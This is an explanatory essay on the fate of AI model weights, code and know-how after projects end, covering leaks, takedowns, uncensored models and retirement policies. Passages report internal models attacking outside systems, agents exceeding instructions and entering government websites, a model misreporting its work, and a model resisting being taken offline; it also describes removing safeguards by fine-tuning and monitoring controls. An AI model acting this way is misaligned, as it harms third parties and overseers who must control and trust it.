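# What Happens to AI Models, Code and Expertise When Projects End or Researchers Leave

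## What a project leaves behind and what its institution was doing for it

Besides a trained model, an artificial intelligence project produces code, collected data, test results, passwords, and people who have learned how to do the work. Projects end for ordinary reasons, such as when a company cuts a budget, reorganizes a team, loses a researcher to a rival or runs out of money. Most of what the project made survives, and some of it still works.

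The most valuable item is usually the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes two ways of handling them. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface (an API). Others publish the weights, which makes the model an open-weight model that anyone can download, run on their own or rented hardware, and alter.

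The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Customising a finished model takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a new one, and NTIA expected that gap to widen. A hospital can use fine-tuning to adapt a general model to medical notes, but it can also be used to remove a model's safeguards, which are meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests or acting harmfully itself.

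Developers add safeguards in training, in the running product and in later monitoring because no single layer is fully reliable. Even so, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers who get ten attempts break through about half the time. Which safeguards remain after a project ends depends partly on where each one sits. A model's training to refuse requests is stored in its weights, so anyone who copies the weights gets it too. A filter that screens users' requests is a separate program, so copying only the weights leaves it behind. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and they count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned for this purpose.

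### The inventory

Model weights can be copied perfectly and don't wear out, but the advantage they give fades. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, so an abandoned or stolen frontier model should have freely downloadable equals within about a year. The model can still do as much harm then as it could on the first day. Developers treat weights as their property and protect them mainly through secrecy and contracts, because it is unsettled whether copyright covers numbers that a machine computed.

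During training, developers also save intermediate checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. Checkpoints can be copied, stored and owned just like the final weights. But they are easy to forget, and a checkpoint saved before safety training is a version of the model without that training.

Training code is smaller still and copies just as easily, but it becomes outdated as software libraries and chips change. The employer normally owns the code its staff write, unless it has released it under an open licence. Training data is bulkier. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), which is some 60 terabytes of text at roughly four bytes a token. The data becomes outdated as the world changes, and its ownership is the most complicated because authors, licensors and users may each have rights in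 part of it.

A working system also leaves data in other people's files. In *AI Debris*, a study of what remains after organisations withdraw AI systems, Frimpong (2026) points out that organisations often record a system's scores and categories as though they were facts. Switching off the system does not correct these records.

Evaluation results and incident logs take up little space and belong to the organisation that made them. They are easy to lose, because often the organisation holds the only copies and its staff have little reason to publish them. They also become hard to interpret once no one remembers how the tests were set up. Frimpong cites a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. The tool was trained on a decade of mostly male hires, and it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon dropped the project and published no post-mortem, and no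 independent auditor ever examined the tool. Frimpong says that we can therefore only infer whether three years of its scores changed how Amazon's recruiters judge applicants.

Access credentials, such as passwords and encryption keys, are short pieces of text that an administrator should cancel when a project closes or an employee leaves. If no administrator remains, they keep working until they expire or someone shuts down the server. Until then, anyone who holds them can use the access, even though the right to it belongs to the organisation that issued them. Credentials can also be lost while they are still needed. If someone loses the only key to an encrypted archive, the archive is effectively lost too.

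A project also leaves behind what its people know. Some of this is tacit knowledge, skill that no document fully records, such as how to keep a large training run stable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND based on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, covers techniques and design know-how of every kind. A company can gather its model weights on a few guarded servers, but not its know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Some ideas need tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences. Workshop participants said that the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Some ideas stay valuable for only weeks before rivals find them independently, others for years. The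 employer can claim particular trade secrets (valuable information that it has taken reasonable steps to keep secret), while general skill belongs to the person who has it, but the two are hard to separate in practice.

### One model on a portable drive

Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a modest model by the standards of 2026, but its round size makes the arithmetic easy. It has 70 billion parameters (individual weights), and at the usual precision each takes two bytes:

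70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

That fits on one portable drive. At full speed, a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer the whole model in about 19 minutes.

Running the model requires loading its weights from the drive into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA lists a minimum of 138 gigabytes for the earlier Llama 3 model of the same size. Its H100 chip, a standard data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs two. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an hourly price of $2.74 per GPU for actual deals in mid-October, against a median advertised price of $3.53. At the lower price, two chips cost $5.48 an hour. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) puts the file at 35 gigabytes if each weight is rounded to half a byte. This is cheaper because a single H100 can then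 hold the model, though long conversations and many simultaneous users require extra memory.

Whoever copies the model file gets the product of everything spent on developing it for the price of a drive, but training the model again would cost millions of dollars. Meta reports 7.0 million GPU-hours on H100s for the 70-billion-parameter version, and the two rented chips that can run the model would need about 400 years to do that much computing. At the October prices, those hours would cost between $19 million and $25 million, not including failed experiments, data or salaries. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of one model's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, while analysts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimated the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

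Matching an existing model gets somewhat easier with time. According to the RAND study, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate held, matching a model two years later would take an eighth of the original computing, but only for people who know the better methods and have the chips, data and engineers to apply them. Know-how takes longer to produce results than a weight file, which can be used at once, but it can improve every later model its holder builds.

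Current open-weight models are far larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026), in *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用*, put the download at about 1.56 terabytes. That still fits on a portable drive and would take about three and a half hours to transfer over the same connection. Running the model is much harder. Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). The outlet estimated that just holding the weights in memory would take 25 well-equipped Mac minis, and the connections between them would be too slow to run the model at a useful speed. Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, also stressed that deploying it at scale takes serious hardware.

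So a model's size does little to stop copying, but it greatly limits who can use the copy. Large models are also more likely to run in commercial data centres, which NTIA counts as a factor in whether legal tools such as takedown requests can work. The data centre's owner can be located even when the person holding the file can't.

### Four things an institution does for safety

The institution behind a model controls access to it. Inside the organisation, it decides which employees can reach the weights. An earlier RAND framework for weight security requires, at the second of its five levels, that weights be kept on servers and never on laptops. For outsiders, the institution controls access through accounts, identity checks and terms of use. It keeps this control only while it holds every copy. Once a copy gets out, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, whoever has it can decide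 who else receives one.

The institution also monitors use. When every request passes through a developer's API, the developer can look for signs of misuse and close the account responsible. It can't do this when someone runs the model on their own machine, because it never sees the requests. That privacy benefits users such as hospitals, but it also hides abuse.

Institutions also repair and withdraw models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month, whose release the company could not reverse. A developer can remove such a model from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, but people who already have the file can keep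 running and sharing it. The French company Mistral AI went further and released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

Someone also has to be responsible for withdrawing a system. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to assign responsibility for replacing or deactivating systems that do not perform as intended. This is sensible advice, but it assumes there is an organisation with staff to assign.

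Finally, the institution is a legal person, so a regulator can fine it or give it orders, and a victim can sue it. This matters most after the system is gone. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authorities had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Frimpong cites government reports from that year showing that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. A fraud-scoring system is very different from a language model, but the case shows that redress can be slow even when the agency still exists, parliament can investigate it and the state can pay. If the operator had been a company that no longer existed, the families would have had to find someone else to claim from.

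### Four endings

How much of this stops depends on how the work ends. The table takes a model whose weights the developer has kept private.

| Ending | Access control | Monitoring | Repair or withdrawal | Legal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A project is cancelled | Continues | Lapses unless someone takes over the task | Withdrawal remains possible; repair loses its staff | Remains |
| A team is dispersed | Continues | Weakens | Weakens | Remains |
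| A researcher leaves | Lost over what the researcher knows | Lost over how the researcher uses it | Impossible: nobody can recall knowledge | Remains, and the researcher is one too |
| An organisation is dissolved | Lost, unless a successor takes over | Lost, unless a successor takes over | Lost, unless a successor takes over | Ceases to exist |

Cancelling a project does the least apparent damage because the company keeps its servers and lawyers, but people stop paying attention to the model. The engineers who could have fixed it now work on something else, and nobody has a reason to check on a stored model that isn't in use. Dispersing a team, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment safety group in 2024, can have a similar effect on models that remain in full use. Logging continues, but fewer people can recognize a worrying entry or have the standing to demand that a model be withdrawn.

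When a researcher leaves, the institution keeps control of its servers, provided that somebody cancels the researcher's credentials, but the researcher's know-how leaves too. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted overwhelmingly agreed that people inside the organisation, and outsiders who try to influence them, are among the main risks to it. They saw policies for departing employees as a critical investment. Such policies can limit which documents a person takes. To protect what the person knows, the former employer has to rely on contracts and the courts, though there is at least a living person to take action against.

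Dissolution is the only ending that can remove all four functions at once. But an administrator or a buyer usually holds the assets for a time, as in the bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2026, and a successor may take on the duties along with the files, or only the files.

The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of its control over access, monitoring and withdrawal when it releases the model. It can still publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone switch. If the developer later dissolves, the main loss is a party to hold responsible.

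It matters whether a law, contract or technical measure applies to the institution or to the thing or person that outlasts it. A fine applies to a company and is worth little once the company has no assets. A confidentiality agreement still binds a researcher who leaves, but someone who remains must be willing to enforce it. Refusals trained into a model's weights stay in the file until somebody fine-tunes them away.

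## Leaked weights: how they spread and what takedowns achieve

Meta's loss of control over the first LLaMA weights is unusually well documented, partly because one of the people who spread them wrote down what he did.

### LLaMA, February and March 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta began offering LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, to researchers on request. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, people at research institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could apply. They had to accept a licence that banned commercial use, and Meta approved them case by case.

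The arrangement lasted about a week. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on Friday 3 March. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* dates the first post to that Thursday, under the name "llamanon". The link led to a torrent, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Someone proposed adding the torrent to Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, next to the application form, to save bandwidth.

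Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who goes by shawwn on GitHub, told The Verge how he found a faster way to download the models, and later posted the interview transcript. His torrent download was going to take more than 16 hours. Among the files that had already arrived, he found the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, and it delivered the models from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. Presser posted a short script, llama-dl, that let anyone download the models through the link.

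Meta switched off the link within two hours. Ninety minutes later, Presser had copied everything to a Cloudflare storage service and pointed the script there instead. Storage services usually charge for each gigabyte downloaded, which can make a popular model expensive to give away, but downloads from this one were free. Presser's announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models.

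In the notes to the script, shawwn recorded that the full set came to 235 gigabytes and took a server in Chicago 98 minutes to download. He also checked his copy against the leaked one by pointing torrent software at his files. The software began sharing them with other users immediately, which meant that every file was identical.

Presser didn't think a Meta employee was behind the leak. Meta had been sending links to approved applicants, and he expected it could identify the leaker by comparing the leaked link with its list. Meta could then have enforced the licence against that person, but this would not have brought the files back.

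Meta publicly stood by its policy. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but that the company still thought its strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was in the worst possible position, because most of the public still had little access to it while any malicious actor who looked for it could get it.

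Users had meanwhile put LLaMA on sites including GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. Meta (2023) claimed copyright in LLaMA and objected to llama-dl in a notice that GitHub's public record dates 21 March, 18 days after the torrent. The notice also covered forks, which are copies of a project in other users' GitHub accounts. But llama-dl contained a download script and no weights, so removing it did not affect the torrent or the copies people had already downloaded.

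People were also adapting the models. One user ran the largest version on a single data-centre GPU, and the programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a MacBook. Meta's restrictions worked best on people already inclined to respect them, such as the Stanford researchers who fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions. They called the result Alpaca but held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta.

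### Whether anyone owns the numbers

GitHub did not have to decide whether Meta's copyright claim was right. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, according to GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, a hosting company avoids liability for what its users upload if it follows the law's notice-and-takedown rules. It therefore has a strong reason to remove whatever a valid notice identifies. The uploader can send a counter-notice saying the removal was a mistake, and the host then restores the material unless the complainant goes to court. The obvious argument for a counter-notice against Meta was that nobody holds copyright in weights.

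That argument has considerable merit, because copyright protects what people create, and no person chooses the individual numbers in a trained model. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal analysis, contrasts weights with compiled software. A compiler also produces numbers that people can't easily read, but it translates code that a programmer wrote by hand, and weights have no such original.

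Developers choose the data, the algorithm and the settings, which might be enough to make them authors under copyright law. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, which takes a European perspective, treats this as debatable because the people who control a training run often can't predict or interpret the result. It considers the functional nature of weights a harder obstacle, since copyright does not cover purely functional things and each weight works like a simple instruction to a machine. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a guide for lawyers, concludes that neither copyright nor patents are likely to protect weights in the United States, which leaves trade secrets and contracts.

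Contracts bind only the people who agree to them, so Meta's licence bound the approved researchers who had accepted it but not a stranger who downloaded the torrent. Even people who download a model lawfully may ignore its terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's open-weight models although the licence explicitly prohibited this. Trade secret law can apply to someone who steals a model, but a file is hard to call secret once thousands of people have it.

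Writers whose work was used to train a model may have a stronger copyright claim over its weights than the developer does. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that weights might be a compressed version of the training texts, in which case copyright in the texts could extend to the weights. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the US statute does not settle whether weights count as a copy. For them to count, someone would at least have to be able to reproduce the work reliably from them. On that reading, a novelist whose book LLaMA could reproduce might have had firmer grounds for a takedown notice than Meta did. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* relayed a Business Insider report that Meta had used copyright to protect its model while arguing against copyright claims by everyone else.

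### NovelAI and Miqu

Anlatan, the company behind the story and image generator NovelAI, tried takedowns after its model and some of its code leaked in 2022. On 30 November, it sent GitHub a notice about a project that linked to the leaked files and contained code from the company's servers (Anlatan, 2022). Anlatan did not name whoever had originally taken the material, but it said this was the second time it had found the same GitHub user distributing it. Whatever Anlatan did the first time had not stopped the user from sharing the material again. The notice also listed 23 forks of the project, because GitHub required a separate entry for each one.

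Mistral reacted differently to the leak of Miqu, a model that an anonymous user posted on 4chan in January 2024. Miqu did so well in users' tests that people began guessing where it came from. VentureBeat reported theories that included a deliberate leak by Mistral and a leak by a rogue employee or customer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had released it. According to The Decoder, Miqu was a compressed version of an old model Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2, and in most tests it matched or beat the best model Mistral had published itself.

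Mensch's post did not ask anyone to delete Miqu, and users later built other models from it. The leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its model or identify whose copy leaked. A watermark may deter a customer who expects to be caught, but it does not make a leaked copy run any worse.

If Presser was right about who leaked LLaMA, both Meta and Mistral had a model leaked by someone outside the company who had legitimate access. Better security on the companies' own servers would not have prevented either leak. A developer that sends weights to customers or researchers has to trust their staff as well as its own.

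### Leaks and break-ins of 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that a routine update included an internal debugging file that pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 source files on Anthropic's cloud storage. Within hours people had copied the code across GitHub. Anthropic called the leak a packaging mistake caused by human error and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

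Competitors could study the tool's design and unreleased features, but they could not run Claude from the code. Claude Code sends requests to a model whose weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic kept the control over its model that Meta had lost over LLaMA.

Handwritten source code also gives a takedown notice a firmer legal basis than model weights do, since copyright covers computer programs. An early version of Claude Code exposed its source code in February 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic removed the software and took the public code down. The following month, GitHub applied one notice from Anthropic (2025) to a network of 438 repositories (project folders), because the network had more than 100 repositories and Anthropic had stated that all or most of the forks (copied repositories) infringed its rights. Using one notice for a network is far quicker than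 listing forks one at a time, as Anlatan had to, but it applies only on GitHub.

Several other incidents in 2026 sound like weight leaks but did not involve leaked weights. In April, Anthropic investigated a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, through a supplier's systems. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but a security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. A developer can stop this kind of unauthorised use by cutting the connection to the model.

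*Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses "escape" to describe models that attacked outside companies during internal testing. In July, Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. People were alarmed by what the models did, which is a separate problem from people copying their weights.

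US developers also worry about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. This can transfer some of the original model's ability without access to its weights. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes direct attempts as fairly simple to stop, but notes that rivals can also buy conversations from third parties.

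None of these incidents put a frontier developer's weights into public circulation, but some of those weights could have been stolen without the public knowing. People learned about the LLaMA and Miqu leaks because the leakers shared the weights openly. A government or company that stole a model for its own use would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

### Why a leak cannot be called back

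Leaked weights can't be recalled like a faulty car part, because nobody knows how many copies exist and the people who have them don't want a replacement. A single surviving copy is enough to replace all the others, as Presser showed when he restored the download overnight. To end the distribution, a developer would have to find every copy, including those on drives that aren't connected to the internet.

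Altered copies are even harder to find. Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes the numbers in the file, so a search for exact duplicates misses it. The uploader can also rename it, and someone who downloads it may not know that it came from a leak. Miqu's testers could only guess at its origin until Mensch explained it. In the Hugging Face discussion *商用利用不可能 no commercial use*, a user called ryuuusyutumodelleaked questioned whether an image model infringed copyright, citing a complaint that Anlatan had sent to Google on 12 November 2022. Another user closed the discussion.

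A correction from the developer reaches only the users who want it. Meta's code for generating text with LLaMA used badly chosen settings, and many early users decided that the model was poor. Presser worked out better settings and shared them on 7 March, and people had an obvious reason to adopt them. But an update that made the model refuse more requests would have had little appeal to someone running a leaked copy, and none to someone who meant to misuse it.

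Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often failed to detect the change. So modified versions of a leaked model can be less safe even when the people modifying it are careful, and the original developer has no way to check those versions.

### Counting the altered models

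Two recent studies counted publicly shared language models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Both looked mainly at open-weight models, most of which developers had published on purpose, so the counts are better evidence of how altered models persist than of how many began as leaks.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how uncensored language models are used in cybercrime, found 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The uncensored models averaged 15,461 downloads each, but fewer than 8% had passed 10,000, so a small number of very popular models raised the average. Hugging Face had flagged 1,916 of the 11,598, about one in six, for violating its content policy.

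The second count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and separates original altered models from repackaged copies. It lists 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original. Output of originals rose from about 89 a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards, once the work had become easier to automate. These figures count repositories, which can hold duplicate weights, and a language model did the sorting, so they are probably a better guide to scale than to exact numbers. The two studies cover different periods and use different categories, so the difference between their totals does not show a trend.

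Copies are much of the reason models stay available after a takedown. 10a Labs found that the people who alter models are mostly not the people who repackage them, as only 24% of those who produced an original also redistributed models. If Hugging Face removes an original, the copies remain in other people's accounts, in other formats and on other sites.

Redistribution is also concentrated, with three accounts producing 52% of the copies. One of them, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face together with its models. Takedowns can therefore remove far more by targeting an account like that than by targeting a typical original.

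Convenience also seems to help altered models spread. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an altered model, and classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious. The other 1,232 could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. New applications grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up before the supply of altered models jumped, while existing ones were becoming easier to install. One family of models, available through a popular download service, powered 30% of the applications.

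This is the best case for takedowns that I can draw from the numbers.

A takedown notice that removes the easiest copy to install may keep some people from using the model, though a determined user will find another copy. It probably achieves more than a notice against the original upload, which few people may be using by then.

### How much an old leak matters

Presser thought the benefits of LLaMA's leak would outweigh the harm. He argued in March 2023 that using a language model for evil takes talent, dedication and time, which bad actors tend to lack, though he could imagine a model being used to phone elderly people and trick them out of their bank details. He also recalled the alarm over GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. He wrote that four years later hardly anyone cared about it, and that it had caused no large-scale harm.

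Early experience with LLaMA partly supported his view. *Runaway LLaMA* describes a chatbot built on the 13-billion-parameter version that users prompted to produce hate speech, but its maker said he had obtained the model legitimately. Access to weights also helps outside researchers study how models fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognises this benefit for open-weight models generally. But a leak is a poor way to provide access because, as the Alpaca case showed, careful researchers may hesitate to share work based on a model they have no clear right to distribute.

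The extra danger from a leak also shrinks once equally capable models are freely available. Sixteen months after the LLaMA leak, Meta released Llama 3.1 70B, a better model of about the same size as the largest LLaMA, for anyone to download. Open models now trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, which suggests that an open model would match a frontier model leaked today sooner than that.

A takedown could do the most good in the first months after a leak, which is also when copies spread fastest. Meta's quickest response to Presser was to switch off the link, which interrupted his downloads for about 90 minutes.

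The argument from newer models assumes that open-weight developers will soon publish a model with the same dangerous abilities. If they held such models back, a leaked one could remain the only public model with those abilities for much longer. An old leaked model can also help attackers against its successors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, where monitoring makes the same search harder. A leaked model could stay useful for this for as long as its developer's current models resemble it, even after better models are free to download.

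## Retired, cancelled and frozen models that stay inside a company

A closed model that never leaks stays with its developer. The developer may retire it after years of public use, cancel it shortly before release, or pause its training until better safeguards exist. In each case, the company can keep the weights in storage. Companies publish detailed timetables for retiring models, but they reveal much less about models they never released.

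### How companies retire a model

OpenAI calls a model "active" while customers can use it and it has no end date, "deprecated" once the company announces a shutdown date, and "shut down" once the standard API stops accepting requests for it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists a "legacy" stage, for models that will get no more updates. Both companies email customers and recommend a replacement. The table combines their policies with a comparison from Kim's *When the Model Retires* (2026).

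| Company | Usual minimum notice | Shorter notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models | 3 months for specialised and image models; about 2 weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | None listed |
| Google | An earliest possible shutdown date, published in advance | 2 weeks for previews |

Retirement dates can change. Google postponed the end of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API, although it promises six months for generally available models, and it gave no reason in its list of shutdowns. Some partners also set their own retirement dates. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, can keep running a version that Anthropic has retired from its own API.

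Users of consumer products may get less warning. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but would not change the API version. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 public posts from a campaign to keep the model. Wu notes that OpenAI never published a fixed, dated copy of the last GPT-4o version it ran in ChatGPT. When the company removed that ChatGPT version from the API in February, researchers could go back only to a copy from November 2024, which OpenAI will shut down in January 2027.

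Many developers don't use the notice they get. Kim matched code changes on GitHub to official retirement dates and estimated that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown. The late share was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. Replacing the Assistants API took more work than changing a model name, which may have made people plan ahead. Human reviewers classed 40% of the late changes as repairs to live products that had broken and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure.

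Shutting down a model ends ordinary access, but the company that made it doesn't have to delete anything. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after the shutdown date, which it could only offer if it still had the weights. In its retirement policy, OpenAI makes no general promise to keep or destroy the weights.

### Models that OpenAI paused or cancelled in 2026

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. On 7 August it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed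 to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication. Many other Astra tasks also remained paused until staff could move them to more isolated computing environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

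OpenAI's staff could still run Astra during the pause, but under closer monitoring. An automated system monitored every use of the model with tools. If it flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing it covered. These details come from OpenAI's own description of its controls, which doesn't include how many people could use the model or copy its weights.

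Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that by 1 September OpenAI was preparing to limit who could use Astra's advanced hacking features. Later that month, the company paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation, Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards."

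About a week after that pause, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was more capable than its predecessor but less honest about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Zeff called it a cancellation. Cancellation is the better word, because OpenAI moved on to later models, and endoflife.date, a website that tracks software versions, lists GPT-6.2 Astra as released on 17 November.

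OpenAI explained why it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, but not what it would do with the weights. It may well have kept them for research, since its staff would want to know why a more capable model had become less honest.

Other models may stay inside their companies for longer. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face attack, which came from internal testing, supports this.

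### Reasons to delete a model and reasons to keep it

Deleting a model's weights prevents anyone from stealing them. It also stops the company, or whoever later buys its assets, from using the model in ways that its developers had ruled out. The benefit may be small for an old retired model, because anyone can download something about as capable. A model that its developer cancelled as too dangerous may be much more capable than any public model, so its theft would do more damage, but safety researchers would also have the most to learn from it.

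The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, committed it to deleting a model's weights if it could not secure them adequately even with temporary measures. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, and Axios reports that it rolled back its commitment to pause training when a model's capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, so the 2024 rule is a poor guide to what the company would do now. In its August statement, OpenAI relied on isolation, monitoring and delay, and did not mention deletion.

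Anthropic has made a much clearer promise to keep weights. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) covers every publicly released model and, from that date, every model in significant internal use. The company will keep these weights for at least as long as it exists, which leaves open what a buyer or liquidator would do with them. The commitment might not cover a model that Anthropic cancels after limited testing.

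Anthropic gave several reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. The company also worries about how models behave when they face replacement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline, and it sometimes behaved harmfully when it had no ethical way to object. Anthropic thinks it could reduce that risk by handling retirement in a way models find less concerning. This is plausible, but the company did not report testing whether a promise to keep the weights changes a model's behaviour.

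The most speculative reason is that models might have interests of their own. Anthropic now interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview procedure and more help for users who had become attached to a model.

*Model weight preservation*, an essay on the moral status of digital minds, describes the commitment as a welcome precedent but argues that the case for it as a direct help to models is weaker than it first appears. A stored file does nothing until someone runs it, so if a model has interests, keeping its weights may serve them only if someone eventually runs it again under conditions that are good for it.

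thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the promise as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, and asked for practical ways to keep some access to old models. Anthropic has since done this for one of them. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the model remained available to paying users after its retirement on 5 January 2026, and to others through the API on request. The company also gave it a newsletter for its essays. It did not commit to doing the same for other models, though its current retirement page expresses the hope of making past models public again at some point.

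### Research that depends on retired models

Scientists often run experiments on closed models, and nobody outside the company can repeat those experiments exactly once the model is gone. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) measured how much research on language technology depends on such models. They downloaded all 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and used an open-weight model to list every AI model in each paper's experiments. They then matched the closed models to the retirement dates that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had published.

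The extraction seems reliable. A manual check of 100 papers found it 94.6% accurate, and a second language model agreed with the first 96.7% of the time.

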